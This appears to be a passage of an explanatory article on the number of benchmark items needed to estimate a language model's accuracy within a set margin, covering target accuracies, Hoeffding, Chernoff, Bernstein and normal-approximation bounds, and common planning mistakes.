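# How many benchmark items are needed to estimate a language model's accuracy within a set margin

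## Deciding which accuracy the score should estimate

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to measure what a language model (a program that generates text) can do. The model's answer to an item is called its response. A grader gives each response a grade of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The grader may be a person, a program that checks the response against an answer key, or another language model. The benchmark score is the average of the grades, so a model that passes 350 of 500 items scores 70 per cent.

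That 70 per cent is an estimate, because the 500 items are a small part of what someone could have asked and because each response depends partly on chance. A language model builds its text piece by piece, and the software picks each piece at random, following probabilities that the model computes. The same model can therefore pass an item in one run and fail it in the next. A setting called the temperature controls how often the software picks less probable pieces. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems from the site LeetCode, most of them at a low temperature. On average, a model passed all five times or failed all five times on about 80 per cent of the problems and had mixed results on the rest.

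Standard formulas give the number of items a test needs for its score to lie within, say, three percentage points of the true value, but they don't define the true value. For a benchmark, the true value has three reasonable definitions, which require different numbers of items.

### Pass rates and the standard error

The item pass rate p_i is the probability that a fresh response to item i passes. We can't observe p_i directly because a single response gives only a 0 or a 1.

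A grade that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has mean p. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The variance is 0.25 for an item the model passes half the time, 0.09 for one it passes nine times in ten, and zero for one it always passes or always fails.

If the whole test were repeated many times, the scores would vary, and their standard deviation (the square root of their variance) is the standard error of the score. If the grades are independent, meaning that chance variation in one is unrelated to chance variation in the others, the variance of the average of n grades is the sum of their variances divided by n². When every grade has the same variance v, the standard error is √(v/n), so halving it takes four times as many items.

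The margin of error, ε, is the largest distance between the estimate and the true value that the evaluator will accept. The confidence level, 1 − δ, is the required probability that the estimate falls within that margin. An evaluator who sets ε = 0.03 and 1 − δ = 0.95 needs a procedure whose estimate is within three percentage points of the true value in at least 95% of repetitions. The confidence interval runs from the score minus the margin to the score plus the margin. Coverage is how often such intervals contain the true value, which can be less often than the stated confidence level.

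### What 95 per cent confidence promises

The 95 per cent in a 95 per cent confidence interval is the probability, before anyone has seen the data, that the procedure will produce an interval containing the true accuracy. If the test then gives an interval from 67 to 73 per cent, it does not follow that the true accuracy lies in that range with a probability of 95 per cent. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this inference the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy". Their simplest illustration is a deliberately silly procedure for estimating a mean from two observations. It reports an interval containing every number if the first observation is the larger, and an empty interval otherwise. The interval contains the true mean half the time, so this is a valid 50 per cent procedure, yet anyone looking at a particular result knows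 for certain whether it contains the mean.

The misreading is very common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people with some scientific training read statistical results. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95 per cent interval, and about 2 per cent recognised all six as false. More experienced respondents did no better. Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire, but studies in Spain and China that used it also found high error rates.

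The fallacy does less harm than usual when someone is planning a test, because the planner has no data yet and is asking how often the procedure will succeed. Two conditions on the 95 per cent success rate matter more. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* states that the rate holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct. The second condition, which is easier to miss, is that the rate refers to repetitions of the procedure, so someone has to decide whether a repetition means the same items with fresh responses or fresh items as well.

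### Three quantities that one score can estimate

The narrowest target is the model's accuracy over a fixed set of planned runs on the benchmark's items. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs of each, where the evaluator fixes the tasks, model version, settings and seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices) in advance. The target is the pass rate over those 4,400 runs. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) treats a model's outcome on each question of a large benchmark as a fixed but unknown 0 or 1. In both cases, the target is uncertain only because the evaluator saves money by observing only some of the outcomes. Once every planned response has been graded, the score equals the target and has no error to estimate.

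The names of the other two targets, benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, come from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology numbered NIST AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is the average of p_i over the fixed set of items in the benchmark. In a repetition, the model generates new responses to the same items.

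Generalized accuracy, θ, is the average of p_i over the population of all potential items similar to those in the benchmark. Each repetition draws new items and generates new responses to them. Estimating θ requires assuming that the benchmark's items were drawn at random from this population, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls a "(hypothetical, infinite, unseen) super-population of questions". Miller makes this assumption to study the skill behind the score instead of the particular questions.

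### A benchmark of four items

Suppose a model has pass rates of 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0 on a benchmark's four items. Its benchmark accuracy is the average, 0.6. If an evaluator runs each item once and the model passes only the first two, its score is 0.5.

If the evaluator wanted the result of that run, the answer is 0.5 and the matter is closed.

When the score is used to estimate benchmark accuracy, all of its error comes from the second and third items, because the outcome on the other two never changes. The four items have variances of 0, 0.09, 0.25 and 0, which add up to 0.34. Dividing by 4² gives 0.02125, and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.146. The score can only be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 each time the evaluator runs the test on these items.

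For generalized accuracy, suppose that these four kinds of item are equally common in the population, so that θ is also 0.6. Each repetition now draws four new items. The model passes each one with probability 0.6, averaged over the four kinds, so each grade has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variance of the score is therefore 0.24 / 4 = 0.06, and its standard error is about 0.245. A score of zero, which was impossible on the fixed items, occurs about once in 40 repetitions. The additional error comes from the differences in difficulty between items.

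| Target | What changes in a repetition | True value | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of this run | Nothing | 0.5 | 0 |
| Benchmark accuracy | The responses | 0.6 | 0.146 |
| Generalized accuracy | The items and the responses | 0.6 | 0.245 |

The textbook formula for the standard error of a proportion s is √(s(1 − s)/n). With s = 0.6 and n = 4, it gives 0.245, which is right for generalized accuracy but about 1.7 times too large for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of its study, shows the same pattern for real models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The conventional interval is valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. The choice of accuracy can also change the result of comparing two models, since some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

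When evaluators run each item several times and count every run as a separate item, the resulting interval can be too narrow for accuracy on new problems and too wide for accuracy on the problems tested. Zhou and colleagues computed this interval for models run five times on each of 99 problems, counting the 495 runs as separate items. For a typical model, it was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for those 99.

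### When the model always gives the same answer

The gap between the two accuracies is widest for a deterministic model, one that always gives the same response to the same item. Every p_i is then 0 or 1, so every p_i(1 − p_i) is zero and one pass through the benchmark gives the benchmark accuracy exactly. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, considers a model that always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the rest. The score is one half on every repetition, but the textbook formula still assigns each grade a variance of 0.25, the largest possible.

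Estimates of generalized accuracy still have error. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives the example of two deterministic models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. The second model is certainly better on those 100 questions. But if the chance of drawing a question that the first model answers correctly is one half, the number it gets right has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 across sets of 100 questions, so a lead of two is weak evidence that the second model would do better on another set.

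Setting the temperature to zero reduces the noise in the responses, but Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature. The setting changes the pass rates themselves, and therefore the accuracy being estimated. For example, if the pass rates of true-or-false items are spread evenly between one third and 1, the average is two thirds. At temperature zero the model always gives its more probable answer, so it passes every item whose pass rate was above one half and fails the rest, and the average rises to three quarters. The setting also doesn't guarantee identical answers. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores varied from run to run even at temperature zero with a fixed seed.

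### Which target to choose

Most writers on the subject think evaluators usually want generalized accuracy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, says "we almost never care about those particular items" and that a score is worth reporting because people expect it to generalize. Wang agrees but names exceptions. One is a test whose public questions people are meant to learn, like the theory test for a driving licence. Another is a set of important open problems, where the goal is to solve those particular problems.

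Ye considers benchmark accuracy the right target for more purposes, namely reporting performance on a published benchmark, auditing a fixed collection such as an item bank, and comparing two models on the same problems. Ye and Wang disagree about the last of these, since Wang's example of two deterministic models is such a comparison. Each is right about a different claim, because saying that the second model is better at this kind of question requires an allowance for the choice of items, while saying that it scores higher on this benchmark does not.

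Wu, Nair and Candès raise a harder objection, which is that people who assemble a benchmark often deliberately choose hard or unusual cases, so the collection may not represent any population of questions that users ask. A standard error for generalized accuracy then assumes random sampling that did not happen. Wu and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to the fixed bank of questions, where it requires no assumption about where the questions came from. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent problems on the site, which are a census of a few months and not a random sample, so they call the population reading "an idealisation" and report both readings.

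Readers may still care about generalized accuracy despite this objection, but an evaluator can't automatically report an interval for it. To make a claim about unseen items, the evaluator has to specify which items and give some reason to think that the benchmark resembles a random draw from them. Without such a reason, the data can support only a claim about benchmark accuracy. Going beyond that requires judgement, however many items the benchmark contains.

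NIST says no single formula fits every purpose, so it leaves the choice to the evaluator and asks only that the report name the accuracy it estimates. The evaluator should choose before the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run anything. This advice is mainly about the capability under test, but it applies at least as strongly to the choice of accuracy, because the number of items needed depends on that choice. Suppose a benchmark's items have pass rates of 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0 in equal shares, and an evaluator wants a standard error of two percentage points from one response per item. The evaluator needs about 213 items to estimate benchmark accuracy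 that precisely, but 600 for generalized accuracy, where 213 items would give a standard error of 3.4 points.

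## Computing the number of items from Hoeffding's inequality

An evaluator who has settled on a target accuracy, a margin ε and a confidence level 1 − δ needs a rule that turns them into a number of items. The simplest rule with a proof behind it comes from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It limits the probability that a score based on n independent grades misses the true accuracy by ε or more:

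P(|score − true accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Here exp(x) is the number e ≈ 2.718 raised to the power x. The evaluator wants this probability to be at most δ. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is ln 40, about 3.689. A margin of five points therefore takes 3.689 / (2 × 0.05²) = 737.8, or 738 items.

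### Where the formula comes from

The proof shows where the formula overestimates the number of items needed and where it depends on an assumption. It begins with Markov's inequality, which states that a quantity that is never negative reaches a level a with probability at most its mean divided by a. If it did so more often, those occasions alone would raise the mean above its actual value. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, applies this to ten tosses of a fair coin. The mean number of heads is 5, so the probability of 8 or more is at most 5/8. The true probability is about 5.5 per cent, so the bound is correct but very loose.

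Markov's inequality gives tighter bounds when applied to a function of the error than to the raw score. Applying it to the squared error gives Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability of an error of at least ε to v/(nε²), where n is the number of items and v is the variance of a grade. With the largest possible variance, 0.25, a margin of five percentage points requires 2,000 items at 95 per cent confidence and 10,000 at 99 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 and 1,060, because its proof applies Markov's inequality to an exponential of the error instead of its square.

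Let X be the grade on an item and p its pass rate, so that the error on that item is X − p. Pick any positive number λ. The score exceeds the true accuracy by at least ε exactly when the errors add up to at least nε, which happens exactly when exp(λ × sum of errors) is at least exp(λnε). The exponential is never negative, so Markov's inequality applies:

P(score − true accuracy ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−λnε) × E[exp(λ × sum of errors)]

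where E[ ] denotes the mean. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, one for each item. If the grades are independent, the mean of this product is the product of the means, so it is enough to find a limit for a single item.

Hoeffding's lemma provides that limit. For any X between 0 and 1 with mean p,

E[exp(λ(X − p))] ≤ exp(λ²/8)

For a pass-or-fail grade, the logarithm of the left-hand side is L(λ) = ln(1 − p + p·exp(λ)) − λp. Its second derivative is q(1 − q), where q = p·exp(λ)/(1 − p + p·exp(λ)). This is the variance of a grade with pass rate q, so it is at most 1/4. Integrating this bound twice from λ = 0, where L and its slope are both zero, gives L(λ) ≤ λ²/8. The lemma also covers partial credit. For a grade x between 0 and 1, exp(λx) lies on or below the straight line joining its values at x = 0 and x = 1, so its mean is no larger than it would be for a pass-or-fail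 grade with the same mean p.

Multiplying the n limits together gives

P(score − true accuracy ≥ ε) ≤ exp(nλ²/8 − nλε)

This inequality holds for every positive λ, so we can choose the value that minimizes the right-hand side. That value is λ = 4ε, which depends on the margin but not on the data, and it gives exp(−2nε²). For the ten coin tosses, where 8 heads is 0.3 above the expected proportion, the bound is exp(−1.8), or about 17 per cent.

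So far the argument covers only scores that are too high. Applying it to 1 − X, which is 1 for a fail and 0 for a pass, gives the same bound for scores that are too low. The probability that the score is too high or too low is at most the sum of the two bounds, which is why the exponential is multiplied by 2.

### Numbers for common margins

| Margin | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
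|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 150 | 185 | 265 |
| ±5 points | 600 | 738 | 1,060 |
| ±3 points | 1,665 | 2,050 | 2,944 |
| ±2 points | 3,745 | 4,612 | 6,623 |
| ±1 point | 14,979 | 18,445 | 26,492 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many items, while raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 per cent takes only 44 per cent more, because the formula depends on the logarithm of δ. No finite number of items gives complete certainty, as *From Samples to Probabilities*, in *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, points out.

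Evaluators with a benchmark of fixed size can find the margin it supports by solving the same relation for ε, which gives ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). For 500 items at 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 6.1 percentage points.

In general, no evaluation method can avoid the steep rise in the number of items needed as the margin ε shrinks. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives upper and lower limits on how many test points any method needs to evaluate a language model if it assumes only that the grades have a bounded range. Both limits grow in proportion to 1/ε², apart from a very slowly growing term that comes from checking the results as they arrive. An evaluator must know something more about the model or the task to need fewer items.

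### What the guarantee depends on

The bound holds if the grades are independent and lie in a known range, and if n is fixed before the test. An evaluator who monitors the score and stops when it looks stable needs a different bound.

Hoeffding's inequality requires the items to be sampled independently. If a benchmark consists of one question copied 738 times and the model always gives the same answer, the score is 0 or 100 per cent, and adding more copies doesn't change it. If the model can answer half the questions in the population that question came from, its generalized accuracy is 50 per cent, so either score is off by 50 points. The formula doesn't account for this because it contains only ε and δ. Real benchmarks have milder versions of the same problem, such as several questions about one passage, so 738 items can be too few.

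Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require the grades to follow a normal distribution, and it holds for 10 items as well as for 10,000. Wang and colleagues chose inequalities of this kind because earlier methods for putting error bars on language-model scores, including bootstrapping (recomputing the score on random resamples of the items), have no guarantee at a finite sample size.

The items don't need equal pass rates either, which matters because no benchmark has items of equal difficulty. *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds* (Gerbessiotis, 2025) restates the two main theorems of Hoeffding's 1963 paper, and both allow each variable to have its own mean. For benchmark accuracy, the grades have different means p_i, and the inequality bounds how far the score is likely to fall from their average. For generalized accuracy, every grade has the same mean, θ. The formula gives the same n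 in both cases.

Hoeffding's inequality also applies when an evaluator carries out a random selection from a fixed bank of planned runs. These draws are made without replacement, so they are not independent, since each one changes what remains. But their average varies less than the average of independent draws, and Hoeffding proved that the same bound holds.

### Why the number is larger than necessary

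The formula gives the same number of items for two accuracies with different standard errors because it ignores useful information. The lemma behind it replaces the variance of each grade with the largest possible value, 1/4, even when the model passes 90 per cent of the items and the variance is only 0.09. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012) states more generally that the bound is the same wherever the mean lies within the range, and that using the mean's location improves the bound.

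Hoeffding's inequality gives more items than necessary even when the variance is 1/4, though the excess is smaller, because Markov's inequality is not exact. With 738 items and a true accuracy of 50 per cent, the score misses by more than five points about 0.7 per cent of the time, not 5 per cent. The normal approximation, covered in the next section, gives 385 items for this case. At a true accuracy of 90 per cent, a miss happens about once in 90,000 tests, so the evaluator gets far more than the 95 per cent confidence they asked for.

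### The Chernoff bound

The most direct improvement is to leave out the step that introduced 1/4. For pass-or-fail grades with average pass rate p, we can minimise exp(−λnε) × E[exp(λ × sum of errors)] exactly instead of first replacing the mean with exp(nλ²/8). The result is the Chernoff bound:

P(score ≥ r) ≤ exp(−n·D(r‖p)), for r above p

D(r‖p) = r·ln(r/p) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

D is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when r equals p and grows as r moves away from p. The same formula bounds the probability of a score of r or less when r is below p. When pass rates differ between items, the bound still holds with p as their average, because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean.

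The Chernoff bound was already in Hoeffding's paper. Gerbessiotis describes the theorem that contains it as the strongest of the Hoeffding bounds, and exp(−2nε²) as a weaker consequence. The weaker bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, which states that D(r‖p) is always at least 2(r − p)², so the Chernoff bound is never worse than Hoeffding's inequality. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* also shows that for a single pass rate p, the probability of a score of exactly r is at least exp(−n·D(r‖p))/(n + 1). For large n, the exponential dominates the factor n + 1, so no bound that holds for all n can have a larger rate in the exponent than D(r‖p).

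Suppose the true accuracy is 0.9 and the margin is five points. The two relative entropies are D(0.95‖0.9) ≈ 0.0167 and D(0.85‖0.9) ≈ 0.0122. They differ because a model at 90 per cent is more likely to score five points too low than five points too high. If the evaluator allows a probability of 0.025 for each direction, the lower side needs more items, ln 40 / 0.01224, which rounds up to 302. If the evaluator requires only that the two probabilities total at most 0.05, 267 items are enough.

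### Bernstein's inequality

Bernstein's inequality keeps the variance in view and has a simpler formula. Kakade, in *Hoeffding, Chernoff, Bennet, and Bernstein Bounds*, derives a bound of this type by replacing Hoeffding's lemma with one that contains the variance v of a grade. For grades between 0 and 1, the probability of a miss in one direction is at most exp(−nε²/(2v + 2ε/3)). Allowing for both directions and solving for n gives

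n ≥ (2v + 2ε/3) × ln(2/δ) / ε²

With v = 0.09 and ε = 0.05, this gives 315 items, only 13 more than the Chernoff bound with equal allowances. The variance accounts for about 266 of them. The other 49 come from the term 2ε/3, which is included because an average of a few grades can stray further than its variance alone suggests. This term accounts for a smaller share of the items as the margin shrinks.

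For a margin of five points, Bernstein's inequality requires fewer items than Hoeffding's only if the true accuracy is above about 63 per cent or below about 37 per cent. At a true accuracy of 50 per cent, it requires 787 items, compared with 738 for Hoeffding's.

Unlike Hoeffding's formula, Bernstein's gives different item counts for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. In the earlier example, a benchmark with pass rates of 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0 in equal shares, v for benchmark accuracy is the within-item variance, the average of p_i(1 − p_i), which is 0.085. For generalized accuracy, v is 0.24. With a margin of five points, Bernstein's formula gives 301 items for benchmark accuracy and 758 for generalized accuracy, while Hoeffding's gives 738 for both.

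These reductions in the number of items depend on knowing something about the accuracy before measuring it. An evaluator who plans for an accuracy of 0.9 and runs 315 items has a 95 per cent guarantee only if the accuracy is at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. If it is really 0.8, Bernstein's inequality guarantees only 78 per cent, although the actual chance that the estimate falls within the margin is still about 97 per cent because the bound is loose. A sensible plan uses the plausible accuracy closest to one half, based on earlier models or a small pilot test.

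The evaluator can also apply the Chernoff bound after the test, without assuming anything about the accuracy. The values of p for which D(score‖p) is at most ln(2/δ)/n form a confidence interval. For a score of 90 per cent on 738 items, this interval runs from 86.7 to 92.7 per cent, whereas Hoeffding's runs from 85 to 95.

### Estimating the variance from the grades

Another way round the problem is to measure the variance during the test. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound that contains only quantities the evaluator can observe. For independent draws from one distribution on [0, 1], with probability at least 1 − δ,

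true mean − sample mean ≤ √(2v̂·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

where v̂ is the sample variance of the grades. The proof combines a Bernstein-type inequality, which requires the true variance, with a second inequality that limits how far the true standard deviation can exceed the observed one. Each gets half of δ. For this reason, 2/δ appears here even though the bound covers only one direction. A two-sided interval needs the bound twice, with δ/2 each time, so the logarithm becomes ln(4/δ).

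The table compares the four bounds at 95 per cent confidence. The Bernstein and Chernoff calculations use a known true accuracy of 0.9, while the empirical Bernstein calculation uses an observed score of 0.9.

| Bound | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 738 | 2,050 | 18,445 |
| Empirical Bernstein | about 660 | about 1,480 | about 9,830 |
| Bernstein | 315 | 820 | 6,886 |
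| Chernoff | 302 | 800 | 6,833 |

At a margin of five points, not knowing the variance removes almost all of the saving in items, because the last term of the empirical bound contributes about 1.5 of the five points. That term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the other term shrinks only as 1/√n, so at a margin of one point the empirical bound needs little more than half as many items as Hoeffding's.

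Part of the remaining gap comes from dividing δ evenly. *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) calculates that this makes a one-sided 95 per cent interval about 11 per cent longer than necessary in large samples, and gives a sharper version that divides δ unevenly. With any bound of this kind, though, the evaluator learns the variance only from the grades, and so can't know exactly how many items will be enough when planning a test.

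### Mistakes in applying the formula

Textbooks often state Hoeffding's inequality for one direction only, with ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2/δ). That version is right for showing, for example, that a model's accuracy is not much lower than its score. A margin of five points at 95 per cent confidence then takes 600 items. But if someone reports the score plus or minus five points from 600 items, the guaranteed confidence is only 90 per cent. Maurer and Pontil, for example, state the one-sided inequality correctly but then describe a confidence interval of length 2√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which as a two-sided interval has a guaranteed confidence of 1 − 2δ.

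The range of the scores causes larger errors. The formula assumes grades between 0 and 1. For scores between a and b, it becomes

n ≥ (b − a)² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Suppose a grader marks essays from 0 to 10 and the evaluator wants to estimate the mean mark to within half a mark. This takes 738 essays, since half a mark is 5 per cent of the range. Leaving out the factor (b − a)² gives 8, which is clearly too few, but a smaller error may go unnoticed. If a test deducts a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, scores run from −0.25 to 1, and a margin of 0.05 requires 1,153 items instead of 738. If two models are each graded from 0 to 1 on the same item, the difference between their grades runs from −1 to 1, and the same margin requires 2,952 items.

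The range has to come from the scoring rules rather than from the highest and lowest scores in the data, because a rare extreme score may not have appeared yet. The formula doesn't apply to a quantity with no upper limit, such as the time a model takes to finish a task.

The third mistake is to apply a guarantee for one model to a whole leaderboard. With 2,050 items, each model's score is within three points of its true accuracy with probability at least 95 per cent. For 20 models, the chances of a larger error could add up to 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the bound doesn't guarantee that all 20 scores are within three points at once. Hoeffding's inequality overstates the chance of such an error, so the actual risk is smaller, but it can still be well above 5 per cent. If every model has an accuracy of 50 per cent, each score is off by more than three points about 0.7 per cent of the time, and the probability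 that this happens to at least one of the 20 can reach about 13 per cent.

The remedy is to give each of M models a share δ/M of the permitted failures. Because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, all M scores are then within the margin together with probability at least 1 − δ. This argument is called the union bound, and it changes the formula to

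n ≥ ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating the accuracy of twenty models to within three points requires 3,714 items, 81 per cent more than for one model. A thousand models require 5,888. These are totals for the whole benchmark, since every model can answer the same items. The models' errors do not need to be independent. If every score is within three points of the model's true accuracy, any model that scores more than six points above another has the higher true accuracy.

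M has to include every candidate whose score could have led someone to pick it, even if only the winner appears in the report. A developer who tries 20 versions of a prompt on a benchmark and publishes the best score has tested 20 systems. That score tends to be too high, because the selection favours versions that were lucky on those items. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* notes that calling data a test set does not make an estimate unbiased if the same data was used to choose the model.

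The union bound corrects for this selection if the developer fixes the list of candidates before seeing any grades. It does not cover a 21st version that the developer writes after studying which items the first 20 failed. Testing that version requires fresh items, which are easiest to get if someone set them aside at the start.

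## Computing the number of items from the central limit theorem

Hoeffding's inequality requires many items because it has to hold for every possible distribution of grades. The central limit theorem gives a smaller number because it describes the distribution that scores approach as a test grows. Most published error bars on benchmark scores and the usual textbook formula for sample size rely on the theorem.

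### From the theorem to the formula

Suppose that the n grades are independent and come from a single distribution with mean θ and finite variance v, so that the standard error of the score is √(v/n). The central limit theorem states that, as n grows, the distribution of

(score − θ) / √(v/n)

approaches the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shape of the distribution of grades doesn't matter.

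If n is large enough to treat the score as normal, it lies within ε of θ with probability of about 2Φ(ε√(n/v)) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. Let z be the distance from zero within which such a variable falls with probability 1 − δ. It is 1.645 for 90 per cent confidence, 1.960 for 95 per cent and 2.576 for 99 per cent. The margin then holds with the required confidence if ε√(n/v) is at least z, which gives n ≥ z²v/ε². A pass-or-fail grade with accuracy p has variance p(1 − p), so

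n ≥ z²p(1 − p) / ε²

For generalized accuracy, p is θ. For benchmark accuracy, the within-item variance replaces p(1 − p). A more general version of the theorem covers items with different pass rates. In the earlier example, where equal shares of the items have pass rates of 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, a margin of five points requires 131 items for benchmark accuracy and 369 for generalized accuracy.

The form with v also applies to partial-credit scores and to quantities with no upper limit, such as the time a model takes on a task, provided their variance is finite.

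The table gives the number of items for 95 per cent confidence.

| Margin | Accuracy 0.5 | Accuracy 0.8 | Accuracy 0.9 | Hoeffding, any accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 62 | 35 | 185 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 246 | 139 | 738 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 683 | 385 | 2,050 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 1,537 | 865 | 4,612 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 6,147 | 3,458 | 18,445 |

The approximation works well at these accuracies. With 385 items and a true accuracy of 0.5, the exact probability that the score falls within five percentage points of the true accuracy is 94.7 per cent. With 139 items and a true accuracy of 0.9, it is 95.2 per cent.

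### Why the number is smaller than Hoeffding's

At an accuracy of 0.9, Hoeffding's formula gives 5.3 times as many items as the normal formula. Using the largest possible variance instead of 0.09 accounts for a factor of 2.8, and the looseness of the bound accounts for the remaining factor of 1.9.

Only the factor of 1.9 remains at an accuracy of 0.5, and it shrinks as the evaluator demands more confidence. Write z for 2ε√n, the margin measured in standard errors. Hoeffding's bound on the probability of a miss is then 2exp(−z²/2). For large z, the probability that a normal variable lands further than z from zero is about

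2exp(−z²/2) / (z√(2π))

The two expressions differ by the factor z√(2π). The number of items depends on the logarithm of the probability, so this factor contributes only ln(z√(2π)), which grows far more slowly than z²/2. The ratio of the two item counts therefore falls slowly towards 1 as the confidence level rises. It is 2.21 at 90 per cent confidence, 1.92 at 95 per cent, 1.60 at 99 per cent and 1.21 when the evaluator allows one miss in a million.

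At other accuracies the ratio tends to 0.25/(p(1 − p)) instead, but the normal formula may be inaccurate at such low miss rates. With an accuracy of 0.9 and a margin of five points, the formula gives 862 items for one miss in a million. The actual miss rate with 862 items is about two in a million, because the far tail of a skewed distribution doesn't follow the normal curve.

### How quickly the approximation improves

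The central limit theorem describes only what happens as n goes to infinity, so by itself it provides no guarantee for 385 items or any other finite number. Hoeffding's inequality, by contrast, holds for every n.

The Berry–Esseen theorem, which Andrew Berry and Carl-Gustav Esseen proved independently in the early 1940s, limits the error at finite n. For independent pass-or-fail grades with the same accuracy p, it states that for every x

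|P((score − p)/√(p(1 − p)/n) ≤ x) − Φ(x)| ≤ Cρ/√n

where C is a constant and ρ measures how lopsided the grades are. Zolotukhin, Nagaev and Chebotarev (2018), in *On a bound of the absolute constant in the Berry–Esseen inequality*, give its value for such data as

ρ = (p² + (1 − p)²) / √(p(1 − p))

Esseen showed that C can't be smaller than about 0.4097. In 2016, Schulz proved that this value is large enough at every n for data with two outcomes. Whether it is large enough for all distributions, including grades with partial credit, is still open. *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) proves that it is for n above about 2exp(10¹⁷), far more items than any test has. For smaller n, the best proven constant is 0.469, so partial credit weakens the guarantee only slightly.

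| True accuracy | ρ | Bound on the error with 100 items | Items that bring the bound down to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.041 | 1,679 |
| 0.9 | 2.73 | 0.112 | 12,543 |
| 0.99 | 9.85 | 0.404 | about 163,000 |

Because the bound shrinks as 1/√n, a ρ that is 9.85 times larger means 97 times as many items for the same guarantee.

At an accuracy of 0.5, the bound is almost exact. A model gets exactly 50 of 100 items right with probability 0.080, so the cumulative probability jumps by that amount at a score of 50 per cent. A smooth curve must therefore be off by at least half the jump, 0.040, on one side of it. At an accuracy of 0.99, the largest error with 100 items is about 0.24, which is well below the bound but still very large for an error in a probability.

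An evaluator can't plan a test with this theorem alone. The chance of landing within a margin depends on the error at both ends, so the normal approximation can overstate it by up to twice the bound. The guaranteed probability is therefore only 91 per cent for the 385 items at an accuracy of 0.5, and only 76 per cent for the 139 items at 0.9. The actual probabilities are much higher because the largest errors usually lie near the middle of the distribution, not at the margin.

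### Planning requires a guess at the accuracy

Like Bernstein's inequality, the formula requires a value for the accuracy the test is meant to measure. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, use the score the evaluator expects. In their example, a model expected to score 80 per cent needs 246 items for a margin of five points.

If the model's accuracy turns out to be 60 per cent, 246 items are too few. The margin at 95 per cent confidence is 6.1 points, and the score falls within five points of the true accuracy only about 88 per cent of the time. If the accuracy turns out to be 95 per cent, 73 items would have been enough by the same formula.

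The cautious choice is p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) is largest. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026) uses this value to judge a shared test of whether language software can detect words whose meaning has changed. The English part has 37 words, so the worst-case margin is about 16 percentage points, and a system that scores slightly higher than another may not be any better.

This caution adds few items when the accuracy is between 0.3 and 0.7, because p(1 − p) is then at most 16 per cent below its maximum. The guess matters much more near 0 and 1. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the variance from 0.0475 to 0.0099 and the number of items by almost four fifths. The normal approximation is also worst near 0 and 1, so an optimistic guess can leave a test too small both because it understates the variance and because the approximation is poor.

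### When the planned margin fails

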